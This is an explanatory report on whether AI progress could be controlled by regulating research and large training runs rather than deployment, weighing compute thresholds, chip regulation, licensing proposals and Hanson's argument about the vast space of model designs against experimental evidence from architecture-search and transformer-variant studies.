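# The Feasibility of Controlling AI Progress by Regulating Research Rather Than Deployment

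## What regulating research instead of deployment would mean

Most rules on artificial intelligence are deployment regulation, which applies when a company releases or sells a system, or when somebody uses one for a given purpose, such as screening job applicants or reading an X-ray. Research-level control would apply before there is anything to release, by limiting which ideas researchers may pursue, which experiments they may run or which models they may train. Its usual target is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work that produces them.

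People who want control before release argue that a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it, because thieves can copy it and its developer can use it internally. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this case and raised the possibility of requiring government licences to develop frontier models as well as to release them. Others call such control unworkable. Some say there are too many possible model designs to police, while Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that anyone could check compliance or that states would hold back for long. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes two poles in the wider debate. Libertarian-minded writers favour "permissionless innovation", in which government only enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. Advocates of precaution would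 restrict the development of frontier models until developers can show that they are safe, and many people hold views between the two.

### From an idea to an application

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose system into six stages, the first of which is data collection. Research starts earlier. Suppose a researcher at a large AI company has an idea for a form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pick out the most relevant parts of a text, that needs less computation. The idea is still only in her head and on a whiteboard. A rule could apply to the subject (no work on this class of methods without a permit), to the researcher herself, to the money that pays for her time, or to publication, but not to a machine, since she has not used one yet.

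Next she tests the new mechanism by training a few small models with it and a few without, then comparing their errors. Each attempt is a model design, which consists of an architecture, a training method and the choices within them. The design space is the set of all designs that somebody could try, and she is exploring a small part of it. At this stage, a rule could apply to computer time, to the records a company must keep of its experiments, or to the size of any experiment run without permission.

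If the results hold up, the company builds the mechanism into its next large model. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, an algorithm uses a broad body of text, images and other data to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. That gives a regulator many more places to intervene. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI rules by the actor they bind and places chip makers, cloud computing providers and data suppliers ahead of the model developer. A regulator could require any of these suppliers to report, obtain a licence or refuse a customer. Toner and Fist, who wrote up expert workshops on frontier AI regulation, thought rules for computing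 providers would be relatively straightforward because a small number of companies ran the big clusters. However, distributed training, which means training one model across many separate computer clusters, has already helped to make many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

After pretraining, developers train a model further by showing it specialised examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage, called post-training, uses less computation than pretraining and a great deal of human labour, yet recent gains in capability have come increasingly from it and from extra computation at the time of use. A rule could apply to particular training methods, to tests that the model must pass, or to the total computation across all stages. A rule that covered only big pretraining runs would miss some cheap and powerful techniques. In distillation, for instance,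 developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it spreads existing capability but cannot directly extend the frontier.

Then the company's own staff start to use the model, often before any customer does. Running a trained model to get answers or actions is called inference, and inference inside the company can look quite different from what the public gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change experimental code and launch training runs. So the finished model may well help to test the next research idea. Taken to its limit, this becomes automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of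 the work instead of people. Kwon and Casper note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has set March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that such uses face limited outside oversight. A rule could govern the model's permissions or the tasks staff give it, or require regular reports on both. Whether any of this is "research" or "deployment" depends partly on wording. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines more than 20 legal texts, concludes that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

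Release takes two main forms. The company can let customers use the model through a website or a software connection that it controls and can close. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing its trained parameters, called weights, which anyone can then download and nobody can recall. A licence, a test or a period of restricted access could come before either.

Finally, a bank, a hospital or a school builds the model into something people use. Rules at this stage can be narrow. In an example from Curl and Rozenshtein, a platform can forbid the use of its AI tools for political advertisements and leave other political speech alone. Rules at earlier stages are blunter, because a model that can write phishing emails can also write honest marketing copy, and a regulator looking at a training run cannot tell which it will be used for. Regulators could also avoid choosing a stage. A paper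 published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, much as American law treats banks and insurers, instead of regulating each model or use.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Compute, or computing power, is one of three inputs to progress in AI. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers measure hardware speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with total FLOP.

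Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which perhaps no model had reached by 2023. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of a leading data-centre chip at that time, would need some 3,200 years to reach that total. A hundred thousand such chips would need just under twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice, since real clusters never run at full speed. One such chip could finish an experiment a million times smaller, at 10^20 FLOP, in about 28 hours.

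A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Its appeal is that compute is fairly easy to define and measure and, for a given type of model, goes closely with capability, as Toner and Fist point out. The qualification "for a given type of model" matters, because methods change. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. As a rough rule, let *C* be training compute and *A* the efficiency of the methods relative to some starting year. Capability then depends on the product:

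effective compute = *C* × *A*

If *A* doubles, a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes only 5 × 10^25, and a threshold set at 10^26 no longer covers it. But a company can also double its effective compute while *A* stays constant, by paying for twice as much computing.

The third input is data, which includes the text, images, recordings and human judgements from which a model learns. Rules could bind data suppliers or require developers to remove dangerous material before training. The inputs can partly substitute for one another. Anderljung and colleagues report that one group's reproduction of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, needed much less training data than the original.

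### Large training runs and the search for better methods

"Regulating research" can mean limiting large training runs, which holds down *C*, or limiting the search for better methods, which holds down *A*. Writers often conflate the two. Koonin, for example, takes some care to separate the use of AI from its development, but groups "frontier research and large-scale training" together under development.

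A regulator would have to monitor different things to enforce a limit on large training runs than to enforce a limit on the search for new methods. A large run needs a great many chips operating for weeks, as well as suppliers of chips and power. The search for methods needs people who know the field, and experiments that may be small. Evidence about chips and data centres therefore bears mainly on the limit on runs. Assessing the limit on methods requires knowing how much compute the experiments use, whether results from small models carry over to large ones, and whether anybody can tell in advance which ideas will matter. The work that a limit on methods would prohibit is usually called restricted research, and is generally work that raises general AI capability.

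A limit on one input can also push effort towards the other. American export controls on advanced chips restricted Chinese developers but not American ones, creating a natural experiment in which researchers can compare the two groups to estimate the controls' effect. Curl and Rozenshtein cite an analysis in which Chinese firms responded by developing models that used less compute.

The licence that Anderljung and colleagues discussed belongs with the limits on training runs. Their paper has 24 authors, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily all agree with every claim. They saw three problems with waiting until release to regulate a model: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread fast. In February 2023 Meta let researchers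 apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

Their remedies range from voluntary certification to fines to licences, and a licence could cover release, development or both. They gave several reasons for including development. Someone might steal or leak a model before its release. Companies test and use models on a small scale first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model, and sell only what the model invents. A licensed developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run. They cited as precedents the American rules for experimental aircraft, which require a special certificate before testing, and the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain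 dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections.

Inspectors can find an aircraft or a vial of pathogen, and at least to some extent a frontier model in training, but not the ideas a researcher works out at a whiteboard. That researcher would presumably need no licence under this scheme. Even for models, the authors thought licensing might be excessive for 2023 systems, and they worried that regulation could strengthen incumbents and burden safety research. Toner and Fist also listed licences to train among the ideas that would be difficult to implement at the time.

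### What "feasible" means

The feasibility of any such control depends on whether a regulator can define the forbidden activity, detect it, stop it, and prevent it from resuming.

Defining what to regulate is difficult. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI". It can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a threshold that changes every year, or any model above a certain level of risk, which would eventually cover models far behind the best. Anderljung and colleagues chose the risk-based meaning and conceded that their definition was not precise enough for a law. Methods are even harder to define this way, because a more efficient form of attention would help a translation app as much as a frontier model.

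Detection depends on verification, the means of gaining justified confidence that another party is obeying agreed rules. A regulator can find out fairly easily whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. Activity inside a company is harder to observe, and Curl and Rozenshtein write that enforcement there has to rely on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. They add that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the penalty, so weak detection also weakens the later steps of enforcement.

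To stop a research activity, a government needs an agency with legal authority, expertise and a budget, and a defendant its courts can reach. A foreign laboratory may be beyond their reach, however good the evidence.

Whether a rule keeps research stopped has to be judged over years. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or beat newly announced results within one to two years; DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. Ways to evade a rule also take time to develop. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so many customers split large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect developers to become similarly inventive in how they count compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP could therefore be easy to define and still fail to keep research stopped.

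How strictly the tests apply depends on the aim, and slowing research is the least demanding one. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A rule that some people escape might still serve that purpose, provided they have to work on a smaller scale than before.

Steering means discouraging some kinds of AI system while allowing others to go ahead. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, asks policymakers to decide which systems are too risky to build, and mentions agents that make long-term plans as a candidate. This approach depends mostly on how risky systems are defined, because someone has to distinguish them from acceptable ones before they exist.

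Halting means that capability stops rising altogether, at least for a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has drafted an international agreement for a halt that would restrict both large training runs and research. Even one capable group that continued in secret for long enough would defeat this aim.

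## The argument that there are too many possible model designs to control

A rule against a kind of research has to describe what it forbids. One option is to describe it by design: a law could name the architecture and training methods behind today's best models and forbid anyone to develop them further. In September 2026 the economist Robin Hanson published an essay against strong global regulation of powerful AI, and part of it argues that descriptions of this sort will not hold. He takes only a few sentences over it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

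1. The most advanced AI systems today share particular structures, so a rule could aim at software with those structures.
2. A vast space of other structures is possible, and even promising.
3. No natural line divides AI from other software.
4. Developers can therefore escape a rule aimed at present structures by building something with a different one.
5. A rule wide enough to stop them would have to cover any system that gives people powerful help with their tasks, which could plausibly mean most software.
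6. So a regulator has to choose between a rule that is easy to escape and a rule that covers most software.

Hanson leaves the escape and the final dilemma for the reader to infer, but they are what give the argument its force.

Much of this argument predates current AI. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed that society abandon technologies that could lead to machines beyond human control. McGinnis argued that building a nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies, whereas many routes lead to a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought, and he expected researchers to discover more. He added that even scientists who wanted to obey a ban would struggle to do so, because they could not predict which discoveries would matter in the long run. Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*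 makes much the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Almost any improvement to today's systems might bring AGI closer, and it seems extremely unlikely that anyone could halt all the projects making such improvements.

McGinnis also wrote that people could do AI research in a garage, and that institutions no richer than colleges were doing it. That was a fair description in 2010, but a large pretraining run now uses tens of thousands of chips. There may still be as many routes to advanced AI as he thought, but the best-known one has become very expensive, and that matters to a regulator at least as much as the number of routes.

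### Drawing a line around AI

Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* opens with a list of what AI was already doing when he wrote it: driving cars, executing complex financial transactions, reviewing legal documents, beating the best human chess players and translating news articles. Until recently, only people could do these tasks, often people with expensive training or a licence. Scherer does not offer this as a legal definition of AI, and it would work poorly as one because it would also cover tax software.

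A definition by structure is much more precise. An inspector could easily apply a ban on "neural networks that use attention and have more than ten billion parameters", for example, but a developer could avoid it by replacing attention with another mechanism. The law could instead define what is banned by its purpose. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers a ban on trying to create programs that learn, perform tasks or answer questions "in full generality". Its author points out that courts already judge mental states, since a killing is murder only if the killer had certain intentions and beliefs. The author concedes that a developer could claim to be building a scientific assistant that is good at thinking and bad at acting, and that a ban would have to cover such assistants too.

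The same author is not very worried about evasion. Researchers generally want to publish and to feel that society approves of their work, so a ban that some people could evade would still slow the field. This is a reasonable answer to Hanson's dilemma for anyone who only wants to slow research, but not for anyone who wants to halt it. One commenter contrasts a law that makes it illegal in the United States to pursue AGI on purpose with a policy under which nobody anywhere does research that could lead to it. The commenter says American export rules on strong encryption arguably made export unlawful for a time without preventing it. Another commenter, plainly hostile to the idea, describes what a ban that nobody could evade might require, which is roughly the wide rule Hanson has in mind: phones and game consoles that work only as terminals for inspected data centres, and a government licence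 to write software.

However, a vague boundary is not enough to establish Hanson's conclusion. Many laws work despite vague boundaries, and borderline cases do not stop people from recognising clear ones. For example, a language model trained with 10^26 FLOP is clearly frontier AI and a spreadsheet is not. Vagueness becomes a serious problem only if developers can switch from clear cases to borderline ones and still get an equally capable model. Whether they can depends on what other designs are possible.

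### What the size of the design space implies

Suppose a model design consists of twenty choices, such as the type of attention, the number of layers and the way the learning rate changes during training, with four options for each. There are then 4^20 designs, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose also that a small trial of one design takes 10^18 FLOP, which is about 17 minutes' work for a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second. Trying every design would take

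4^20 × 10^18 ≈ 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP

This is about 11,000 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, and far more than the largest published training runs used. Running it on a hundred thousand such chips would take almost 350 years. The real number of possible designs is much larger, since many choices have more than four options and researchers keep inventing new ones.

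A large design space hinders the people searching it as well as the regulator policing it. If only one of the 1.1 trillion designs were any good, a group trying designs at random would almost certainly fail to find it, and the regulator could ignore the rest. Adding more bad designs would not improve the group's chances.

The compute needed to find a good design by random search depends on the fraction of designs that are good, not on the size of the space. If one design in a million is good, the space contains about 1.1 million good designs, and a random search would need about a million trials to find one. That takes 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of a single run at the threshold. If one in a billion is good, the same space contains about 1,100 good designs, and a random search takes around 10^27 FLOP, as much as ten such runs.

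Researchers also do much better than picking at random. In the best case, each choice would affect performance independently of the others, and a researcher could start from any design, try the three alternatives for each of the twenty choices, and combine the best options. She would need 61 trials, including the starting point, which one chip could run in about 17 hours. Real choices interact, so she would actually need somewhere between 61 trials and a trillion, and knowing that there are 4^20 possible designs does little to narrow that range.

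A regulator can also ban many designs at once. A rule against a single option in a single choice outlaws a quarter of the space, some 275 billion designs. If the regulator bans one option in each of the twenty choices, only 3^20 designs remain, which is about 3.5 billion, or 0.3% of the original total. This could severely restrict developers, or hardly affect them if the banned options were never important.

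The argument therefore depends on three claims besides the large number of possible designs. Good designs must be fairly common outside the range the rule forbids. Researchers must be able to find them in trials too small for a regulator to notice, which requires that results in small trials help predict results at full scale. Finally, developers must be able to train the new design without the inputs a regulator can watch. Hanson comes close to asserting the first claim when he calls other structures "promising", but he gives no evidence for it. If a promising structure still needed a hundred thousand chips, its developer could avoid the wording of a law, but a regulator could still watch the chips.

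### Rules that ignore design

The main reply to the argument is that a rule on those chips need not mention design if every competitive design depends on the same scarce supply of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a delay called Plan A, which relies on the American and Chinese governments to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that would otherwise arrive in 2030. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay of July 2026, defends the plan against the charge that it would intrude on everyone's home. Plan A primarily regulates specialised AI chips. A leading example, Nvidia's H100, costs $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones do not contain one. Combining hundreds of weaker chips works badly, because delays and memory limits make each of them much less useful than its raw speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised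 training run so far has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

If this is right, switching between most of those trillion designs would not help a developer evade control, because the developer would still have to get the chips. The reply also avoids the problem of defining AI, because a regulator can count chips without deciding which software is intelligent.

Regulating hardware could fail if a new design ran well on different hardware. Current chip rules are based on the assumption that frontier models need processors built for many parallel calculations. Hanson anticipates the proposal to regulate hardware and objects that a regulator might begin by monitoring only AI chips and data centres, but people could soon use other kinds to make powerful AI.

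The harder case is a method that needs far less compute. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP with present methods. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and costs $40,000, a training run of about twelve days would require about 100,000 chips, costing about $4 billion. A more efficient method would reduce the number of chips and their cost in proportion to the compute it saved.

| Compute needed with the new method | Chips for a twelve-day run | Price of the chips |
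|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (no improvement) | 100,000 | $4 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP (a tenth) | 10,000 | $400 million |
| 10^23 FLOP (a thousandth) | 100 | $4 million |
| 10^20 FLOP (a millionth) | 1, for only 28 hours | $40,000 |

Real clusters are slower and would need more chips, but the pattern is the same. After a tenfold improvement, the project would still be large and hard to hide. After a thousandfold improvement, a small company could afford it, and it would shrink to 0.1% of frontier scale, which decentralised training has already reached. A regulator would then have to track clusters of only a few hundred AI chips, and might have to worry about ordinary hardware as well.

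Hanson estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions with AI has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. If training costs fell at the same pace, a thousandfold drop would take about three years at his central figure, a little over six at the low end and two at the high end. But the price of answers also falls when chips get cheaper or when a company distils a large model into a small one, and neither reduces the compute it takes to train a frontier model from scratch. Measurements of training efficiency are more direct evidence. The cost also fell while companies were free to run enormous experiments that a regulator would presumably have stopped.

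Hanson also concludes from falling costs that the scope of regulation would have to keep growing. Each year more firms and countries can afford to build, buy or rent AI above any fixed level of power, so a rule covering all such AI would have to extend to more of them "without obvious limit". A treaty between the United States and China, which some advocates think would suffice, would soon need more members. Regulators might try to avoid this by covering only the most powerful systems at any given time and relaxing the rules for the rest. Hanson replies that if the rule really holds back the leaders, everyone else will catch up and come under it too.

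A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in Washington, partly supports Hanson's conclusion. It predicts that rising costs will leave perhaps only an oligopoly at the frontier, while better algorithms and hardware quickly make it cheaper to train models that match an earlier state of the art. The number of developers who can reach any fixed level may therefore grow even as fewer can reach the frontier. Hanson's conclusion holds for a rule meant to keep everyone below a fixed level permanently, but it is much weaker for a rule meant to last a few years or one meant to govern only the leading companies as they advance.

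A cap on large runs might slow the growth in scope by slowing the research that drives it, but perhaps not by much. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the 2023 debate about pausing AI, suggests that a pause would slow algorithmic progress only very slightly, by leaving researchers fewer big models to test their ideas on, and would not slow hardware progress at all. A 17-minute trial on one chip would certainly not prompt an inspection. The reply from shared inputs is therefore good for laws that limit large training runs, but much weaker for laws that try to limit the search for better methods.

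A regulator could instead attach the rule to measured capability and forbid, for example, any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. This rule would not cover a spreadsheet, however loosely one defined AI, and developers could not evade it by using an efficient new method. But a model has to be at least partly trained before anyone can test it. At a laboratory that had declared its work, an inspector could test intermediate versions and stop the run as the scores approached the limit. She would not know to test a model that an undeclared group was training on a hundred chips. The capability rule would give a court a workable definition of the offence, but the police would still have to find the offender, and would want the chip records to do so.

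### What experiment and measurement would have to settle

The dispute now depends largely on facts about AI research, including how often alternative designs match the standard ones when both get the same compute, and whether the designs that perform best in small trials also perform best in large models. If good alternatives are rare, or if results from small trials don't hold for large models, then the large number of possible designs mostly helps the regulator.

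Another open question is how much compute researchers have spent looking for better methods, including on ideas that failed. A final recipe may take little compute to run even if finding it took a great deal. It also matters how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability is falling, and how much of that fall depends on experiments at the largest scale. A method that cuts compute by a factor of a thousand only in models trained with 10^26 FLOP would not help a group that has to stay small. If methods do become that efficient at small scale, the question is then how far beyond 0.1% of frontier scale people can push training on scattered or ordinary hardware.

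## Experiments comparing model designs

In the late 2010s many researchers worked on neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, trains them and keeps the ones that score best. They wanted to spare experts the work of designing networks by hand, but they also produced evidence on how common good designs are.

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, defined a space of image-recognition networks small enough to test completely. Every network had the same overall frame, filled with copies of a small building block called a cell. A cell had at most seven nodes and nine connections, and each inner node performed one of three standard operations. This gave about 423,000 designs, excluding duplicates. The team trained each design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, three times at each of four training lengths, for about five million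 runs in all.

Most of the designs classified more than 90% of the test pictures correctly. The best reached 94.32%, and a cell modelled on ResNet, a well-known human design, reached 93.12%. Only 11 other designs were statistically indistinguishable from the best, and a randomly chosen design had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being in this top group. This result measures the fraction of good designs, which the arithmetic about random search had to assume. The project took more than 100 years of processor time, or very roughly half an hour for each full-length run. At that rate, 50,000 random trials would occupy a hundred processors for about ten days. A guided search would need fewer trials, because designs that differed by only a few changes tended to score similarly, and over a third of the space lay within six changes of a top design.

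### Random search and random wiring

If good designs are common, a clever search program should have little advantage over chance. Li and Talwalkar tested this on two standard tasks in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). One task was to design the repeating cell of a small language model for the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The cell had eight nodes. Each node took its input from an earlier point in the cell and applied one of four functions, so there were 8! × 4^8, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells.

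Their simplest method picked cells at random and abandoned the weak ones early. Using as much computation as one graphics processor performs in two days, it tried more than 300 cells, the best of which had a perplexity of 56.4. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.) ENAS and DARTS, two leading search algorithms, had published scores of 56.3 and 55.7. A second random method, which saved time by letting candidates share trained parameters, scored 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another. A hand-designed language model beat all the automatically designed cells with 54.4. On CIFAR-10, the simple method's best design had an average error of 3.03%, against 2.76% for DARTS. Random search was therefore competitive, though it did not always match the best algorithm.

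In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each search algorithm ten times and compared its chosen designs with single random draws. This was an even harder test for random selection, because it could not pick the best of several hundred designs. Their Penn Treebank cells had twelve nodes, which allows about 8 × 10^15 possible designs. The random cells had an average perplexity of 60.1, against 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for a third algorithm, NAO. On CIFAR-10 the algorithms beat the random draws by less than half a percentage point. The algorithms did poorly partly because they shared parameters between candidates as a shortcut, which distorted the candidates' ranking. When the team removed parameter sharing, search for image networks clearly beat random sampling.

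Yu and colleagues concluded from this that researchers had already constrained the search space so tightly that even a random design from it was good. People had chosen the frame, the permitted operations and the number of nodes before any program began to search. The result is therefore very weak evidence about how well random designs work outside that space.

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, loosened one of these constraints, the wiring. They built networks in stages of 32 nodes and used standard mathematical procedures for generating random graphs to choose which nodes to connect. With 496 possible connections among 32 nodes, a single stage has 2^496, or about 10^149, possible wiring patterns. They trained five networks from each procedure and reported the average rather than the best result. On ImageNet, a much harder test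 with a thousand categories, networks from their best procedure averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50 at about the same compute. In another comparison, their method reached 81.6%, below the 82.9% of the best networks from architecture search, though those networks used about 50% more computation and trained for longer.

Networks from the same procedure usually differed by only a few tenths of a point, whereas the best and worst random procedures differed by about three points. People had also settled most of the design, including the operation at every node, the division into stages and the training method, and left only the wiring random.

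### Changes to the transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture built around attention. Researchers have proposed many modifications to it, but developers have adopted few. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. They rebuilt dozens of published variants in one codebase and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens (word fragments), with the same settings and roughly the same number of parameters or operations, and tested the models on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

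Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly small adjustments, such as a different activation function (the simple formula applied to each unit's output), changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes developed in the same codebase the team used. Poor reimplementation could have explained the failures, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all said it was correct.

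These results are discouraging for a company looking for an advantage, but a developer trying to get round a ban on one component only needs a replacement that performs as well as the original. It matters to her whether changes that fail to help are harmless or damaging, and a more recent study makes it possible to count how many are of each kind. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions, with the same data and settings and almost exactly the same compute. They also repeated the standard run with different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance.

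The standard model averaged 48.3% on twelve tests. Of the 19 modified versions, 15 scored within one percentage point of it, and the other four scored 2 to 16 points lower. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many methods. At least among designs close to the standard transformer, many perform about equally well and a few perform badly.

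Bad variants can be hard to recognise from the usual measurements, such as prediction error. The worst variant replaced softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into shares adding up to one, with a sigmoid function that treats each score separately. Its prediction error during development was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but it scored 16 points lower on the tests.

### Do small trials predict large models?

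Zhao and colleagues then trained 12 of the modified versions at 3 billion parameters. The seven promising versions that finished training all still beat the standard model, and two that had done badly before did badly again. However, the best version at the smaller size came sixth, and one that had been seventh came first. This change in order could be chance, because there were so few versions and most had only one run. The small trials therefore seem to have shown which changes helped, but gave little indication of which helped most.

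Three other versions broke down during training. One of them, HybridNorm, had been one of the two strict winners at the smaller size. The team restarted it from three random starting points, and it collapsed each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Different settings might have prevented the collapse, but a developer who had seen only the 1.2-billion-parameter result would have had no warning of it.

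Over a wider range of sizes, even the question of which design is better can change its answer. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models from ten architecture families, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. These are the scores of four of the families on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

| Size, with parameters of the standard transformer | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolutions | Performer |
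|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Small (60 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Base (223 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 53.4 |
| Large (738 million) | 78.3 | 77.1 | 65.6 | 52.4 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | no result |

An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer by repeatedly altering the original transformer. It did slightly better than the standard transformer at the two smallest sizes but worse at all the others, even though its largest version used more computation per pass than the standard one. Researchers who stopped at 60 million parameters would have picked the wrong design. Performer, which replaces ordinary attention with an approximation that needs less computation, hardly improved with size. The standard transformer improved most with size, although it was not the best at every size.

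The Evolved Transformer also did poorly when Narang and colleagues rebuilt it, so this machine-made design failed two later tests after a promising start. Today's language models could search more widely than a method that picks from a fixed menu of operations, but their designs would still need to be reimplemented by other people and trained at larger sizes before anyone could rely on them.

### Replacing attention

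Zhao and colleagues tested only changes within the transformer. A ban on attention would force developers further from that design. With ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A state-space model such as Mamba avoids this growth by keeping a running summary of fixed size. Linear attention reduces the work similarly by simplifying the comparisons, and a hybrid uses attention in some layers and a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest.

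A fair comparison gives each architecture the same compute and lets it use that compute well. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) describes such a comparison between transformers and Mamba models. The researchers trained models of up to four sizes, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, at each of five compute budgets from 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, then fitted a curve to find the best size for each budget. Joining the best points across budgets gives a line for each architecture, and the lines show whether the gap between the architectures grows or shrinks as compute increases.

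*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports a comparison of this general kind between transformers, purely linear recurrent networks (which, like Mamba, carry a fixed-size summary) and hybrids of the two, with 60 million to 760 million parameters. In the usual formula, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is

*B* / *D*^β

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *B* and β are constants that researchers estimate for each architecture. The hybrids had a clearly lower *B*, while the exponents did not differ measurably. A lower *B* with the same β means a constant proportional saving. If β were 0.3, for example, a *B* that was 10% lower would allow a developer to reach the same data-related error with about 30% fewer tokens, whatever the size of the run. On this evidence a hybrid would be slightly better than the transformer it replaced, provided the pattern continues far beyond 760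 million parameters.

Designs without any attention have reached larger sizes. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares models of about 3 billion parameters that write text in blocks by refining a rough draft, instead of one token at a time. The Mamba and hybrid versions had 11 to 13% more parameters than the attention version. They matched its quality and needed about the same computation per token on short texts. At 64,000 tokens, the Mamba version needed 26% as much computation per token as the attention version.

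Linear attention has also recovered somewhat since Performer's poor results. In *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), a modified form improved with size at about the same rate as ordinary attention, though in models that process images. A family of designs that fails one year may therefore work a few years later, once somebody finds the right adjustment. In all three of these 2026 comparisons, the researchers tested a design they had built or modified themselves, so they had more reason than a neutral tester to get the best out of it.

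### Designs far from the known ones

Hanson's claim that other structures are promising applies to a much wider range of designs than any of these experiments covered. A Mamba model differs from a transformer in how it carries information along a text, but both are layered neural networks that learn by gradually adjusting their parameters on a large body of data. No experiment described here tested a system that learned in a fundamentally different way.

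The usual method of comparison also puts unfamiliar designs at a disadvantage. Holding the settings fixed is fair between similar designs, but researchers arrived at those settings by working with familiar models. Narang and colleagues checked how much this might matter by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With standard settings its error was 2.40, against 2.18 for the ordinary transformer after equal training, and Zhao and colleagues report that 23 of the 25 attempts still fell short. Tuning was apparently not the main problem in that case. A truly new kind of system might still need years of adjustment before a comparison was informative, so its failure in a first trial would be weak evidence that it could never work.

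### What a ban on one architecture would achieve

If a law prohibited SwiGLU, the activation function in the standard model of Zhao and colleagues, developers could switch to GeGLU, a close relative that scored within a tenth of a point of it. If the law prohibited softmax, they would have to choose a replacement more carefully, because sigmoid performed very badly, while Softpick did slightly better than softmax. A ban on every form of attention would be more disruptive, but the Mamba results suggest that a competent laboratory could still find a substitute, at least for models of around 3 billion parameters. Legislators could also ban state-space models and hybrids, but this would prohibit the technology inside many harmless products, and they would still have to amend the law whenever someone published another alternative.

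Finding a substitute also takes little compute. One of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The study by Zhao and colleagues, including the larger models, used roughly 10^22 FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

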